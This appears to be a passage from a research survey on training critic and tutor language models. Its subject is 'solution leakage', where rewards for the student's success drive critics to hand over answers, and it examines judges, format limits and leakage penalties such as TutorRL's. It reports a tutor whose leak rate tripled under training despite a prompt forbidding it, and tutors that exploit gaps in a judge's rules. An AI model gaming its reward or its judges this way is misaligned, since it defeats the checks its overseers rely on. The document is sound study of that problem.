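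The definition has two conditions, and either could cause a judge to miss feedback that gives the solution away. The information must be confidential, which is hard to apply when the teacher had no reference and worked out the solution itself. It must also help "trivially", so a judge could pass a reply that gives the whole method as long as the student still has some work to do. Cupiał and colleagues do not report comparing the judge with human raters. They also used only one student, Gemma 4 26B, in the audit, and a teacher may give more away to a weaker student that keeps failing.

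A sample dialogue from the same study shows feedback that this definition might allow. The task is a puzzle from ARC-AGI, in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The student saw that the output contains four copies of a shape arranged in a cross, but it reflected two of the copies instead of rotating them. The teacher diagnosed that error, then gave the correct transformation for all four copies and explained how rotation changes their dimensions. The student's next grid was correct.

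Inferring the rule is most of the difficulty in an ARC-AGI puzzle, so a judge that counts revealing a decisive step as giving the solution away would probably flag the reply. A judge that looks for the answer itself would pass it, because the reply never shows the finished grid. The audit did not include ARC-AGI, so it is unknown how its judge would have ruled. Cupiał and colleagues present the dialogue as an example of a teacher and student cooperating successfully.

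### Leaks spread over several messages

A low leak rate per message can add up over a long exchange. In the experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, the teacher gave at most nine replies per exchange. If each reply independently had a 5% chance of leaking the solution, about 37% of nine-reply exchanges would contain a leak (1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37).

Several replies that are harmless on their own can also give the solution away together. If each one supplies an intermediate result, the student only has to combine them. The tutors that broke a calculation into questions like "2+3=?" did this within one conversation. Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, studied learners who collect the pieces across separate conversations.

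In one of their problems, a bus travels at 54 km per hour for 3 hours and then at 41 km per hour for 2 hours, and the fare is 7 cents per km. The solution has four steps: 54 × 3 = 162, 41 × 2 = 82, 162 + 82 = 244, and 244 × 7 = 1,708 cents. A learner can ask for one of these values in each session, or ask for a full worked solution to the same problem with different numbers and then repeat the method. That worked solution contains none of the four values, so a detector that searches for them finds nothing.

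Muttineni and colleagues built a filter that keeps a record of what each learner has seen. It works as follows:

1. A model breaks the problem into steps and labels each with its operation, such as multiplication.
2. The filter records every value that the tutor's replies have stated and every operation that a worked solution has demonstrated.
3. Before releasing a new reply, it works out which steps the learner could now complete. A step counts if the learner has its inputs and has seen its operation.
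4. It withholds the reply if the learner could reach the final answer, or could derive more than half of the steps that the learner has not already completed alone.

The researchers compared this filter with one that checks each reply for the final answer and another that applies the same rule but erases its memory when a session ends. The table shows how often a scripted learner got the answer from two small tutors, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini.

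| What the filter checks | One step per session, Qwen | One step per session, Phi | Renumbered copy, Qwen | Renumbered copy, Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Each reply | 9% | 21% | 58% | 100% |
| Each session | 6% | 7% | 58% | 100% |
| All sessions together | 6% | 7% | 8% | 18% |

Remembering earlier sessions made no difference when learners asked for one step at a time, because the problems had only four steps and the single-session filter already blocked most requests. It made a large difference for renumbered copies, since the other two filters blocked none of the copies that would have passed with no filter. Most of the remaining leaks occurred when the model that breaks problems into steps failed to match a copy with its original. The experiment used 60 arithmetic problems from six templates, and arithmetic is unusually easy to divide into labelled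 steps.

Definitions differ on whether a worked copy of a problem gives the solution away. Kadir allows parallel examples as help, provided that they don't release the answer to the problem itself. Under the definition that counts any method that leaves only arithmetic to do, a worked copy does give the solution away. A critic could likewise solve a twin of the problem in full, and the reviser would need only to substitute the numbers from its own problem.

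It is easier to track how much feedback has given away when it comes from a critic than when it comes from a tutor with returning students, because all the critic's rounds concern one known problem. A judge can read the whole exchange at once and ask what the reviser still had to work out.

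## Do instructions and output formats stop critics from giving solutions?

Detectors find handed-over solutions after the critic has written them. Developers also try to prevent them by telling the critic not to give solutions or by restricting what its message may contain. In training, a critic that breaks these rules is not penalized unless a separate check blocks the message or lowers the reward.

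### Instructions and fixed fields

Xie and colleagues instruct CTRL's critic, "Do NOT provide direct solutions." It must fill in three fields: an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. The critic's reward, which is based on the solver's success, doesn't enforce the instruction.

The instruction still affects where training starts. Untrained models mostly follow such instructions, as the low leak rates in the audit of thirteen teachers suggest, and if a critic never leaks, the training algorithm has no leaks to reinforce. But the phrase "direct solutions" is vague. A critic could give a complete numbered plan for a new algorithm and arguably still comply, because a plan is not a program.

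A critic that obeys a ban on giving answers may still fail to diagnose the error. In the biology study by Furuhashi and colleagues, which banned answers, only 69% of GPT-5's messages identified the learner's error.

Fixed fields determine which headings appear, but not what the critic writes under them. A vague analysis followed by complete instructions for the fix still fits CTRL's format. *Double-Checker* (2025) uses the same three fields and, like CTRL, requires "actionable" suggestions, which encourages the critic to dictate the fix. There is a good reason for the requirement. In a preliminary experiment in *RefCritic*, a critic trained only by imitation judged 80.6% of solutions correctly, but its feedback raised accuracy on a mathematics competition only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Its comments often located the error without offering usable guidance.

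*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) limits the critic to one or two high-level suggestions, in order to stabilise training and keep critiques consistent. This leaves less room for a full solution, but the critic can still state the decisive step in one suggestion.

An output field is certain to exclude a solution only if its wording is fixed. *ReCrit* (2026) uses templates to challenge an answer, ask for verification or express support. Because the templates contain no knowledge of the task, they can't provide a solution or diagnose an error.

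In *CriticGEC*, Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how such a restriction affects Chinese grammar correction. They used F0.5, which combines precision and recall but weights precision more heavily. The reviser scored 19.03 without feedback, 18.50 when the critic could only accept the answer or reply "Incorrect; please try again", and 46.44 with full critiques. The full critiques also dictate corrections, so diagnosis does not account for all of that difference.

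### Reading CTRL's critiques

Xie and colleagues print a critique of a faulty program for a problem about numbers arranged in a circle. A string records whether each neighbouring pair is equal (E) or unequal (N), and the program must decide whether any numbers fit the string. It assigns numbers one after another around the circle, then checks the last pair.

In its analysis, the critic blames the point where the circle closes, but doesn't explain which assignment goes wrong or give a string on which the program fails. Its suggestions are much more precise. It recommends a union-find structure to track which positions must hold the same number, and tells the reviser to put each pair marked E in the same set, check that each pair marked N is in different sets, and answer based on whether there is a conflict.

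The critique gives a complete and correct algorithm in words. On the levels of disclosure it is a dictated fix, and its diagnosis gives little more than a rough location. It doesn't mention the much simpler rule that the string is inconsistent only when it contains exactly one N. In that case, the equalities around the rest of the circle force the pair marked N to be equal too.

The other critique is of the program that counts some substrings twice. Its analysis comes close to the cause by mentioning a failure to consider the overlap between substrings that meet both conditions. But the next claim, that the program doesn't consider every possible substring, is false because both of the program's counts are correct.

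The suggestions follow the false claim. They are to go through every substring with nested loops and count the zeros and ones in each, and none involves removing the double count. This too is a dictated fix, and the reviser doesn't need the partly correct diagnosis attached to it. The advice works because LeetCode limits the string in this exercise to 50 characters, so there are at most 1,275 substrings.

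A third critique shows that the same critic can diagnose errors well. The task is to check that every odd position in a list holds an odd number. The critic correctly explains that the program also requires even numbers at even positions, and the fix follows directly from that explanation.

Three selected examples can't show how often the critic dictates fixes. None of them contains any code, perhaps because the instruction worked or because this critic could rarely have written a correct program.

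### Indirect signs in the revised programs

Programs revised with feedback from CTRL's critic resemble the originals less than those revised with feedback from the untrained critic, with an average similarity of 0.313 against 0.482. This is what we would expect if CTRL's critic often replaced the solver's approach. Xie and colleagues gave variables standard names before comparing the programs' text, so renaming alone doesn't explain the difference.

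However, a reviser might rewrite most of its code after an excellent diagnosis, since most of the first attempts were wrong and a program built on the wrong algorithm may need replacing. The critic may also have learned from its first training examples to ask for a fresh start. Comparing similarity before and after reinforcement learning would help separate the effects of the reward and imitation, but Xie and colleagues compare the final critic only with the untrained model.

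Timeouts are another sign. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, 10.54% of first attempts ran out of time. The share rose to 16.61% after the trained critic's feedback but fell to 8.93% after GPT-4o's. Xie and colleagues attribute the rise to more comprehensive solutions that take longer to run. The substring critique suggests another explanation, that the critic sometimes recommends checking every possibility because that method is easy to describe and code.

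A slower program can still be better, for example if the original was fast only because it skipped necessary work. The share of programs that passed rose from 30.54% to 33.21% despite the timeouts. Speed is also a poor measure of whether a critic handed over a solution, since critics can dictate a fast algorithm, such as union-find, as easily as a slow one.

Both signs fit a critic that prescribes new methods, but neither is strong evidence that the reward taught it to do so. A judge could settle much of this by grading how much of the solution critiques disclose before and after reinforcement learning, but Xie and colleagues report no such results.

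### Length limits

During reinforcement learning, CTRL's critic can write at most 768 tokens (words or word fragments). This rules out very long programs, but the corrected substring program takes only about a hundred tokens, and the answer "12" takes one or two. In *CriticGEC*, the average critique is 72.3 Chinese characters long and the average corrected sentence is 54.5, so a limit that leaves room for a typical critique also leaves room for a typical complete correction.

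A tight length limit could even encourage critics to hand over solutions, because stating an answer takes less space than explaining an error. It can also remove useful diagnoses. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* tested this with its method, CriticOPD, in which a fixed teacher model lists the errors in a smaller student model's wrong solution. The student keeps its text up to the last listed error, rewrites the rest using the feedback, and then trains on the rewrite. The scores are the student's average accuracy on six sets of maths problems, solved without feedback.

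| Limit on the critique | Critiques cut off | Student's later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 79% | 51.72% |
| 1,024 tokens | 27% | 52.78% |
| 2,048 tokens | 6% | 53.72% |
| 4,096 tokens | 3% | 53.31% |

The two shorter limits did worse, probably because the software discards an unfinished item at the end of a critique and the student never sees that diagnosis. Each figure comes from a single training run. Differences below about half a point are comparable to the variation between runs, so the gap between the two longest limits is weak evidence that either is better.

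*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) found a similar pattern in web page design. Revised pages scored 38.5 on average after the shortest critiques and 54.0 after the longest. The paper reports this only as an association, because the experiment did not control or randomise critique length.

### Screening the first examples

Many critics learn their format by imitating example critiques, so developers can remove bad examples before training. For CTRL, Xie and colleagues removed critiques that explicitly mentioned the hints from running the program. This prevents the critic from referring to a hint it won't have later, but a critique can still pass on everything in the hint without mentioning it. *RefCritic* also screens its examples for leaked solutions.

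*CriticGEC* shows how a second filter can undo the work of the first. A large model reads the original sentence, an attempted correction and a reference correction, and writes a critique. Chang and colleagues then filter the results in two steps:

1. They remove critiques that reveal how they were made, for example by using the phrase "reference answer".
2. They have another model revise the attempt using the critique, and keep the critique only if the revised sentence matches the reference exactly.

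The first filter removes mentions of the answer, but the second favours critiques that dictate it. Many sentences have several good corrections, and a diagnosis leaves the reviser free to make any of them. If the reviser's correction differs from the reference, the critique fails the second filter, however accurate it was. A critique that dictates the reference wording is much more likely to pass. A solver-success reward creates the same pressure, although Chang and colleagues use no reinforcement learning.

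In one example, the critic both diagnoses the error and gives the solution. It explains that the sentence expresses a sufficient condition where it needs a necessary one, then says to use the same conjunctions as the reference. In another, the trained critic keeps alternating between recommending "a foundation for" and "a safeguard for" instead of accepting the sentence, although either wording would be acceptable.

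Two human raters judged 95% of 200 sampled suggestions to be valid, but they did not assess how much work the suggestions left to the writer. *Critique-RL* also selects its first examples by whether the revision was correct, which pushes its critic toward giving solutions before reinforcement learning begins.

### Hiding the critic's reasoning

Some critics reason at length before writing their feedback, and that reasoning can easily contain a full solution. In *RefCritic*, the critic produces reasoning, a verdict and a comment, but the reviser gets the comment without the reasoning. This stops the reviser from copying an answer the critic mentioned while checking the solution.

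The critic can still repeat that answer in the comment. The prompt forbids this with "Do not expose any answer!", but neither of the method's two rewards depends on obeying it. During reinforcement learning, the average output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for one critic and from 3,000 to 8,000 for another. Longer reasoning may help a critic diagnose the error, but it may also help it solve the problem and leak a correct answer. Hiding the reasoning therefore doesn't clearly reduce the incentive to leak.

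### Removing code and answers

A filter can remove forbidden material from a finished critique even if the critic ignores its instructions. But a filter that removed code would leave all three of CTRL's published critiques unchanged, because the union-find and nested-loop methods are written in prose.

CriticOPD's prompt forbids the critic to state the final answer or write an expression that evaluates to it, and adds, "Describe the method, not the result." The critic can still dictate a fix, and the instruction to describe the method even encourages it to. In the default version, the software then appends the reference answer to the feedback, so the student receives it anyway.

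A variant omits the appended answer and adds the filter described earlier, which drops listed errors whose feedback contains the answer. The table shows how the student's later accuracy varied with the feedback it received while rewriting.

| Feedback during the rewrite | Student's later accuracy |
|---|---|
| Critique and answer | 54.57% |
| Critique without the answer | 53.72% |
| A general remark that the solution contains errors | 53.11% |
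| Answer only | 48.67% |
| No feedback or rewriting | 50.18% |

Removing the answer from the feedback lowered the score by less than a point. Giving only the answer was worse than giving no feedback, probably because the student learned to state answers without the reasoning behind them. A solver-success reward wouldn't reflect this harm, because it scores the rewrite and not what the student learns from it.

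The general remark did almost as well as the critique without the answer. The student still got some information, though, because it restarted from the last error the critic had found. The paper also reports that when the teacher hasn't seen the answer, 73% to 81% of the errors it lists are real. It doesn't give a leak rate or the number of items the filter removed, so it doesn't show how well the filter prevents handover.

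### Quoting the error

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter format, which limits the critic to five errors and 120 words in total. Each error takes one line, with an exact quotation of up to ten words from the student's solution and a short sentence explaining what is wrong there. The format has no field for suggestions.

For the substring program, a good critique would quote the line that adds the two counts and explain that the program counts some substrings twice. A checker can confirm that the quotation is exact, which at least ties the critique to the attempt. But the critic could quote the right line and then write "subtract the overlap" or "the output should be 12". The prompt doesn't forbid either, because Maniparambil and colleagues designed the format to locate errors, not to prevent leaks.

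Their own examples contain such leaks. In one problem, the student must find a residue, a number that describes how a function behaves near a point where it is undefined. The student answers 0 instead of 1. GPT-5.2 quotes a faulty sentence and explains which term the student overlooked, then adds "so residue at 0 is 1". In a logic puzzle, the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B breaks the format and copies the full reference answer at the end.

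Maniparambil and colleagues measure how well critics find errors and follow the format. On three sets of problems, GPT-5.2 quoted text within five sentences of a real error in 57% to 67% of wrong solutions, and at least 95% of its quotations were exact. Qwen3-1.7B, criticising its own solutions, came that close to an error in only 18% to 21% of cases, and 64% to 77% of its quotations were exact.

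They also tested the two halves of the format separately. They had a model reread each wrong solution with all or part of the critique in view, and measured how its predictions changed just after the first error. The table gives the results for the logic puzzles, relative to the normal variation in correct passages. A higher number in the first column means a stronger reaction at the error, and a lower number in the second means less support for the student's next words.

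| Part of the critique shown | Reaction at the error | Support for the student's next words |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation and reason | +0.75 | −0.62 |
| Quotation only | +0.71 | −0.16 |
| Reason only | +0.48 | −0.47 |

The quotation mainly shows where the error is, while the reason does more to help the model avoid it. Allowing only quotations would stop the critic from giving solutions in almost all cases, because it could only repeat what the student had written. But a diagnosis needs the cause of the error, so the critic must be allowed to give a reason, which also lets it give the answer.

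Maniparambil and colleagues had Olmo-3-32B-Think resume its own wrong solutions to 19 problems that it had failed in all eight attempts. It succeeded 9.3% of the time when it restarted from the sentence a critic had flagged, with the critique in view, and 4.3% when it restarted from a fixed point with only a prompt to correct itself. The critic had read the reference solution, and the researchers don't report how often its critiques leaked the answer, so the gain could come from the better starting point, the diagnosis or a leaked answer. Neither this experiment nor CriticOPD trains its critic with a reward for the solver's success, so it remains unknown whether critics would keep to these formats if leaking raised their reward.

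## Do penalties for leaking work, and what do they cost?

A *leakage penalty* subtracts an amount from the critic's reward whenever a detector finds that the critic handed over the solution. The fullest test of such a penalty comes from tutoring, where Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained the same tutor, later called TutorRL, with penalties of several sizes and with no penalty.

### How TutorRL scores a conversation

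The tutor starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, and teaches a student, a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The tutor receives the problem but not the reference answer, and its prompt tells it never to reveal the answer. The student alone solves each training problem between 1% and 60% of the time. The tutor holds eight conversations about each problem, and GRPO scores them against one another.

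S is the share of the student's eight attempts after the conversation that are correct. A judge model also gives four verdicts on the conversation. Two concern leaks. The other two concern style, and go against a tutor that writes overlong messages, does most of the talking or mixes languages. Leaving aside some small terms for formatting and length, the reward is:

- R = S if all four verdicts are favourable
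- R = S − λ if any verdict is unfavourable

The weight λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is the same for one objection as for four, and the same for a slip near the end as for a complete solution in the first message. A tutor can also be penalized λ without leaking anything, just for talking too much.

Suppose a student gets eight of eight attempts right when the tutor states the answer, and three of eight when the tutor only guides. The judge objects to the leak and accepts the guidance. The table shows the rewards in both cases, and what they would be under a "hard" variant, in which any objection replaces the whole reward with −λ.

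| Weight λ | Guiding | Leaking | Leaking, hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

A critic no longer gains by leaking once the penalty weight λ exceeds the difference in solve rates, 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, so a weight of 0.5 is too small here. When λ is above 1, a conversation that draws an objection always scores less than one that doesn't, because S can't exceed 1.

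The two variants also differ when all eight conversations about a problem leak. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the ordinary penalty cancels out and the most effective leak gets the best score. Under the hard variant, all eight rewards are equal, so the tutor learns nothing from the group.

All this assumes a perfect judge. If the judge objects to a share p of leaking conversations and a share q of the others, the weight at which leaking stops paying becomes

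λ = (S when leaking − S when guiding) / (p − q)

A judge that catches half of the leaks and raises no false alarms doubles the required weight in the example to 1.25. If it also flags a fifth of the good conversations, the weight rises to about 2.1. If it flags leaking and good conversations equally often, no weight is enough. Requiring four favourable verdicts catches more leaks but also raises more false alarms. With a 10% false alarm rate per verdict and independent errors, 34% of good conversations would be penalised by λ.

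### What the penalty bought

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 new problems and used a different model, Gemma 3 27B, to judge the leaks. The gain is the student's solve rate after the conversation minus its solve rate before.

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Conversations that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
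| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Hard variant, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the leak rate, even though the prompt still forbade the tutor to reveal the answer. This is direct evidence that rewarding solver success can override an instruction. The student solves about 25% of such problems alone, so a gain of 36.2 points takes it to roughly 61%. That is close to the 66% that the untrained tutor model solves by itself, as we would expect if the student were mostly copying the tutor's answers, right or wrong.

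Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 reduced leakage by 64 points and gain by 5 points. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced leakage by another 20 points and gain by another 10, so about six times as much gain was lost for each point of leakage removed. Every tutor trained with a penalty still did better than the untrained one on both measures.

How much the lost gain matters depends on what the feedback is for. Raising λ from 0 to 1.5 lowers the gain by 15 points, some of which must have come from the student copying answers. A teacher wouldn't miss those, but users who want a working program would get correct solutions 15 points less often.

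Leakage doesn't fall steadily as the weight rises. It goes up from 10.6% at 0.75 to 18.4% at 1.0, then drops at 1.25, where the tutor is better than the one at 1.0 on both measures. With 500 test conversations per tutor, a gap of about eight points is unlikely to come from chance in the test, but it could easily come from chance in training, since the table has only one result per weight. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated conversations add variance and can make training unstable. The broad trend is convincing, but the table is a poor guide to choosing between 0.75 and 1.25.

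Letting the tutor plan in hidden text raised the hard variant's gain from 12.6 to 20.5 points but lowered the gain at λ = 1.5 from 21.2 to 17.0. Leakage rose by about two points in both cases.

A penalty can also carry too much weight in the reward, because a tutor can avoid leaking by giving little help. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the solve rate from the hard variant, so that the tutor only had to satisfy the judge, it leaked in 3.4% of conversations, but its students gained just 7.6 points, less than with the untrained model. LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's tutoring model, leaked even less, at 0.9%, and its students gained only 4.3 points.

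### What the penalty left in place

The judge's instructions explain why some of the shortcuts survive. They prohibit the tutor from giving the full answer upfront, revealing every key step in one message, or walking through the whole solution without involving the student, but allow it to correct mistakes and clarify gradually. A tutor that asks questions like "2+3=?" nominally involves the student in every step. That shortcut appeared mainly under weak penalties. However, the calculator conversation, in which the tutor announces 81 and then asks for the answer, comes from the tutor trained at λ = 0.75, which has one of the lower leak rates in the table.

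The penalty also did not improve diagnosis. MathTutorBench, a set of tests for tutoring models, includes a task in which the model must locate the mistake in a student's solution. The untrained model scored 0.39 out of 1, the tutor trained without a penalty scored 0.36, and those trained at λ = 0.75 and 1.25 scored 0.36 and 0.35. On a task about guiding the student, a scoring model rated 37% of the untrained model's replies above a human teacher's, compared with 57% for the tutor trained at λ = 1.25. The penalty seems to have changed how the tutor talks to students without making it any better at finding their errors. This makes sense, because finding the error affects the reward only by helping the student succeed.

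The tutor became only slightly worse at solving math problems itself. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the hard variant solved 73.6%, compared with 75.4% for the untrained model.

### The same tutor under a stricter test

In 2026, Macina and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on TutorRL, retested it and found leaks in 82.8% of its conversations. They don't state which penalty weight they retested, but no tutor trained with a penalty had exceeded 25.1% in the original table.

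The untrained model helps explain the gap. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the same weights in both studies, but its leak rate rose from 29.3% to 92.9%, so most of the difference must come from how the researchers ran and judged the conversations. The studies used the same student model and took their problems from the same collection, but differed in at least four ways.

| | 2025 test | 2026 retest |
|---|---|---|
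| Judge | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| What counts as a leak | Giving the answer upfront, all the key steps at once, or the whole solution without involving the student | Providing the solution, or leaving the student only a triviality |
| Maximum length | 16 turns | 22 turns |
| Limits in the tutor's prompt | Never reveal the answer | Never state the answer first, and don't name the method before the student has tried something |

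Conversation length can't explain much of the difference between 29.3% and 93%. If the tutor writes half of the turns and each of its messages is equally likely to leak, a rate of 29.3% over eight messages implies about 4% per message. At that rate, 38% of conversations with eleven tutor messages would contain a leak, far below 93%.

The definition of a leak is a more likely cause. Macina and colleagues print detailed rules for the judge they used in training. Under these rules, a tutor leaks if it names the key method before the student has made an attempt, or lays out a path that leaves only arithmetic. Phrasing the step as a question still counts, so "what do you get when you factor out x?" is treated as telling the student to factor out x. Small models give away steps like this very often. However, the paper doesn't print the leak instructions for Gemini, the judge in the retest, so it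 is a guess that Gemini applied the same rules.

Gemini may also detect leaks that Gemma misses. Earlier comparisons of judges on identical conversations found differences large enough to account for most of the gap. TutorRL may also have performed poorly with a prompt that wasn't used in its training, although this wouldn't explain the jump for the untrained model. Neither study changed one factor at a time. Having Gemini judge the 2025 conversations under both sets of instructions would separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the definition.

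The retest also exposes a weakness in the original evaluation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used one model to judge leaks in training and another in testing, which guards against a tutor that exploits the quirks of a particular judge. But both judges followed the same instructions, so a tutor that learned to exploit gaps in them would have passed both. On the original measure, the strongest ordinary penalty cut leakage by about four-fifths relative to the untrained model, while on the later measure, training cut it by about a ninth.

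Some models do well on the stricter test. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and larger model with no training as a tutor, leaked in only 9% of conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 5%, though it was judging itself. TutorRL's replies had also improved in some respects. When Macina and colleagues had models write a single reply in the middle of a human lesson, a scoring model rated TutorRL's reply higher than the teacher's in 67% of cases, up from 60% for the untrained model. For their own tutors, they replaced the adjustable weight with pass-or-fail gates and changed what the student had to solve.

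### Penalising particular words

Searching for forbidden words is a penalty that takes less compute. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, tested one on agents that handle customer service requests. In their method, the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is given privileged information, such as the tool calls a stronger model made when it completed the same task, while the student must do the task without that information. The method aims to let the student benefit from what the teacher learns.

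A leak here means that the agent mentions the hidden information in its messages. The detector searches for ten words and phrases, including "hint", "secret" and "correct tool calls", and each occurrence carries a penalty of 0.1. The task reward ranges from −1 to 1.

Leakage rose during training with all three kinds of privileged information. It was highest when the teacher was given only the names of the tools, and lowest when it was given hints the model had written itself. Penaloza and colleagues report that the penalty reduced leakage, but not substantially, and did not noticeably change task performance. Leakage did not increase when they evaluated the model in its student role.

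The penalty did little harm but also had little effect, perhaps because a successful run that contains the word "hint" once still earns far more reward than a failed run without it. The study provides little evidence on whether a penalty can stop handover, because the detector looks for ten phrases rather than for leaked solutions. It would miss "The answer is 12", which contains none of the phrases, and flag "Here is a hint: check the overlap", which contains one but leaks nothing.

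The same method also has a subtler penalty that needs no word list. It compares how probable the teacher's words are with and without the privileged information, and penalizes the teacher for text that is probable only with that information. Penaloza and colleagues added the keyword penalty after noticing that words like "hint" scored very high on this comparison.

Such a penalty would discourage a critic that sees the reference answer from stating it without deriving it. Suppose the critic writes "12" with probability 0.5, but would have written it with probability 0.001 if it hadn't seen the answer. In the simplest version, the penalty for that word is ln(0.5 / 0.001) ≈ 6.2, before weighting. If the critique has already worked through the problem and arrived at 12, both probabilities are high and the penalty is close to zero. So the critic could still hand over a complete solution if it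 showed the working.

The penalty would also discourage some good diagnoses, because if the critic noticed an error only after seeing the answer, a sentence about that error is improbable without the answer. Penaloza and colleagues instead use the comparison to keep the teacher's behaviour close enough to the student's for the student to learn from it. Mentions of the privileged information rose even with this penalty.

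### Penalties and filters for other faults

Some methods for training critics do penalise bad critiques, but for faults other than leaking. Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, describe a method called SCOP, in which one model solves a problem, criticises its own solution and then corrects it. The model writes eight corrections after each critique. The critique's reward is

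m / 8 + h

where m is the number of correct corrections and h is a penalty for what Bao and colleagues call hallucination. In the basic version, h is −1 if the critique finds fault with a solution whose answer was right, or finds no fault with one whose answer was wrong. Otherwise it is 0.

The penalty covers a case that the solver-success reward misses. If a critique reports a nonexistent error in a correct solution and the model ignores it, all eight corrections may still be right. The penalty lowers that critique's reward from 1 to 0. Adding a bonus of 1 for critiques without either fault raised average accuracy on four sets of maths problems from 76.1% to 78.5% for one base model, and from 67.2% to 68.6% for another.

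The bonus does not penalize leaks. As with *RefCritic*'s two rewards, a critique that correctly calls a solution wrong and then states the answer can earn full marks, and the bonus would add the same amount for leaking the answer as for diagnosing the error.

One critique that Bao and colleagues present as a success both diagnoses the error and gives away the answer. The problem requires simplifying a fraction, and the solution multiplies by x twice and arrives at 12. The critique correctly identifies the faulty step, explains the mistake and writes out the corrected expression. It then adds that the correct answer is 10, so the model can give the right answer without using the diagnosis.

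The critique also says that two of the steps are correct "in both solutions", although the model had written only one. The phrase probably comes from the first training examples, which a larger model wrote while comparing each attempt with a reference solution. A search for words like "hint" or "secret" wouldn't find it.

SCOP's reward could include a leakage penalty, and the formula for TutorRL gives an estimate of the weight it would need. The critic considered earlier, which sees the reference answer, succeeds every time by leaking and a third of the time by diagnosing, so with a perfect judge the weight must exceed 0.67. For a critic that doesn't see the answer and can solve only 40% of the problems itself, 0.07 is enough. Withholding the reference answer therefore allows a much smaller penalty to work, though the critic may diagnose less well without it.

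Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, use a filter instead of a penalty. A weak model criticises a stronger one, and the stronger model then learns to behave as if it had received the critique, without seeing it. A critique enters the training data only if it passes two checks:

1. The strong model's revised answer is correct.
2. The critique is relevant and useful as guidance for revising.

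The second check exists because a reviser can produce a correct revision even when the critique is vague or irrelevant. The check filters out such critiques, but it can pass one that states the right answer, which is certainly relevant and arguably useful as guidance. To exclude that kind of critique, the check would also have to measure how much work the critique leaves to the reviser.

In a preliminary experiment by Jin and colleagues, the strong model tried each GPQA science question 16 times. It reached a correct answer at least once on 83.8% of questions without critiques, and on 90.4% when the weak model criticised each try. The figure rose to 92.4% when the researchers took a single critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one and reused it for all 16 tries at the same question.

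They conclude that good critiques contain guidance that transfers from one attempt to another. They may be right, but a critique that gives away the answer would also transfer perfectly, and on a multiple-choice test a single letter is enough to do that. A diagnosis of an error in one attempt should help much less with attempts that contain different errors. Leaks probably don't explain all of the benefit, because critiques also raised the 16-try figure on IFEval from 77.8% to 90.8%. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about things like format, so it has no single answer to give away. A critic can still dictate the fix there by telling the model which instruction it missed and what to write instead.

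## Does testing on a new reviser or a new problem remove the incentive?

Penalties leave the test as it is and punish handover when a judge notices it. Researchers can also change the test itself, in three ways:

- A *held-out reviser*, a model that played no part in training the critic, reads the feedback and tries the same problem.
- In a *near-transfer test*, the usual reviser reads the feedback and then tries a new variant of the problem.
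- With *masking*, the tester hides the critic's words before the reviser's final attempt, so the reviser sees only what it wrote itself.

In the earlier handshake problem, the solver answered 20 for five people, but the correct answer is 10. For a variant with seven people, the correct answer is 21. The table shows when each of three pieces of feedback leads to a correct final attempt.

| Test | "The answer is 10." | "Divide your total by two." | "You counted every handshake twice." |
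|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reviser, same problem | If the reviser copies it | If the reviser follows it | If the reviser finds the repair |
| Held-out reviser, same problem | If the new reviser copies it | If the new reviser follows it | If the new reviser finds the repair |
| Usual reviser, seven people | Never | If the reviser follows it | If the reviser finds the repair |
| Same problem, critic's words hidden | If the reviser has already written "10" | If the reviser has already written the halved total | If the reviser has already written the reason or the repair |

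The stated answer becomes useless only when the test uses a new problem. No test in the table favours the diagnosis over the dictated fix, which requires less work from the reviser in every case.

Masking also requires the reviser to write something between reading the feedback and taking the test. A frozen model does not remember the feedback, so if it saw only its first attempt during the test, every critique would have the same expected reward and the critic would learn nothing.

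### Held-out revisers

A critic trained with one reviser can learn wording that suits that reviser in particular, and testing it with a reviser not used in training can reveal this. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write advice for a cheap model, then gave the advice to a stronger one. In one task, the advisor had to learn the review length each user wanted from the reward alone. It earned 0.94 out of 1 with GPT-4o mini, the model it was trained with, but less with GPT-5, because its advice was "especially tailored" to GPT-4o mini. Advice on calculating taxes transferred better. An advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%.

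*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* measures the effect of matching a critic to its reviser more directly. Three critics started from the same weights, and each trained with a different reviser. Each then helped produce training data for the same writing model, Qwen3-8B. That model's score rose by 3.63 points with the critic fitted to it and by 2.75 and 2.29 points with critics fitted to two smaller models, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the match.

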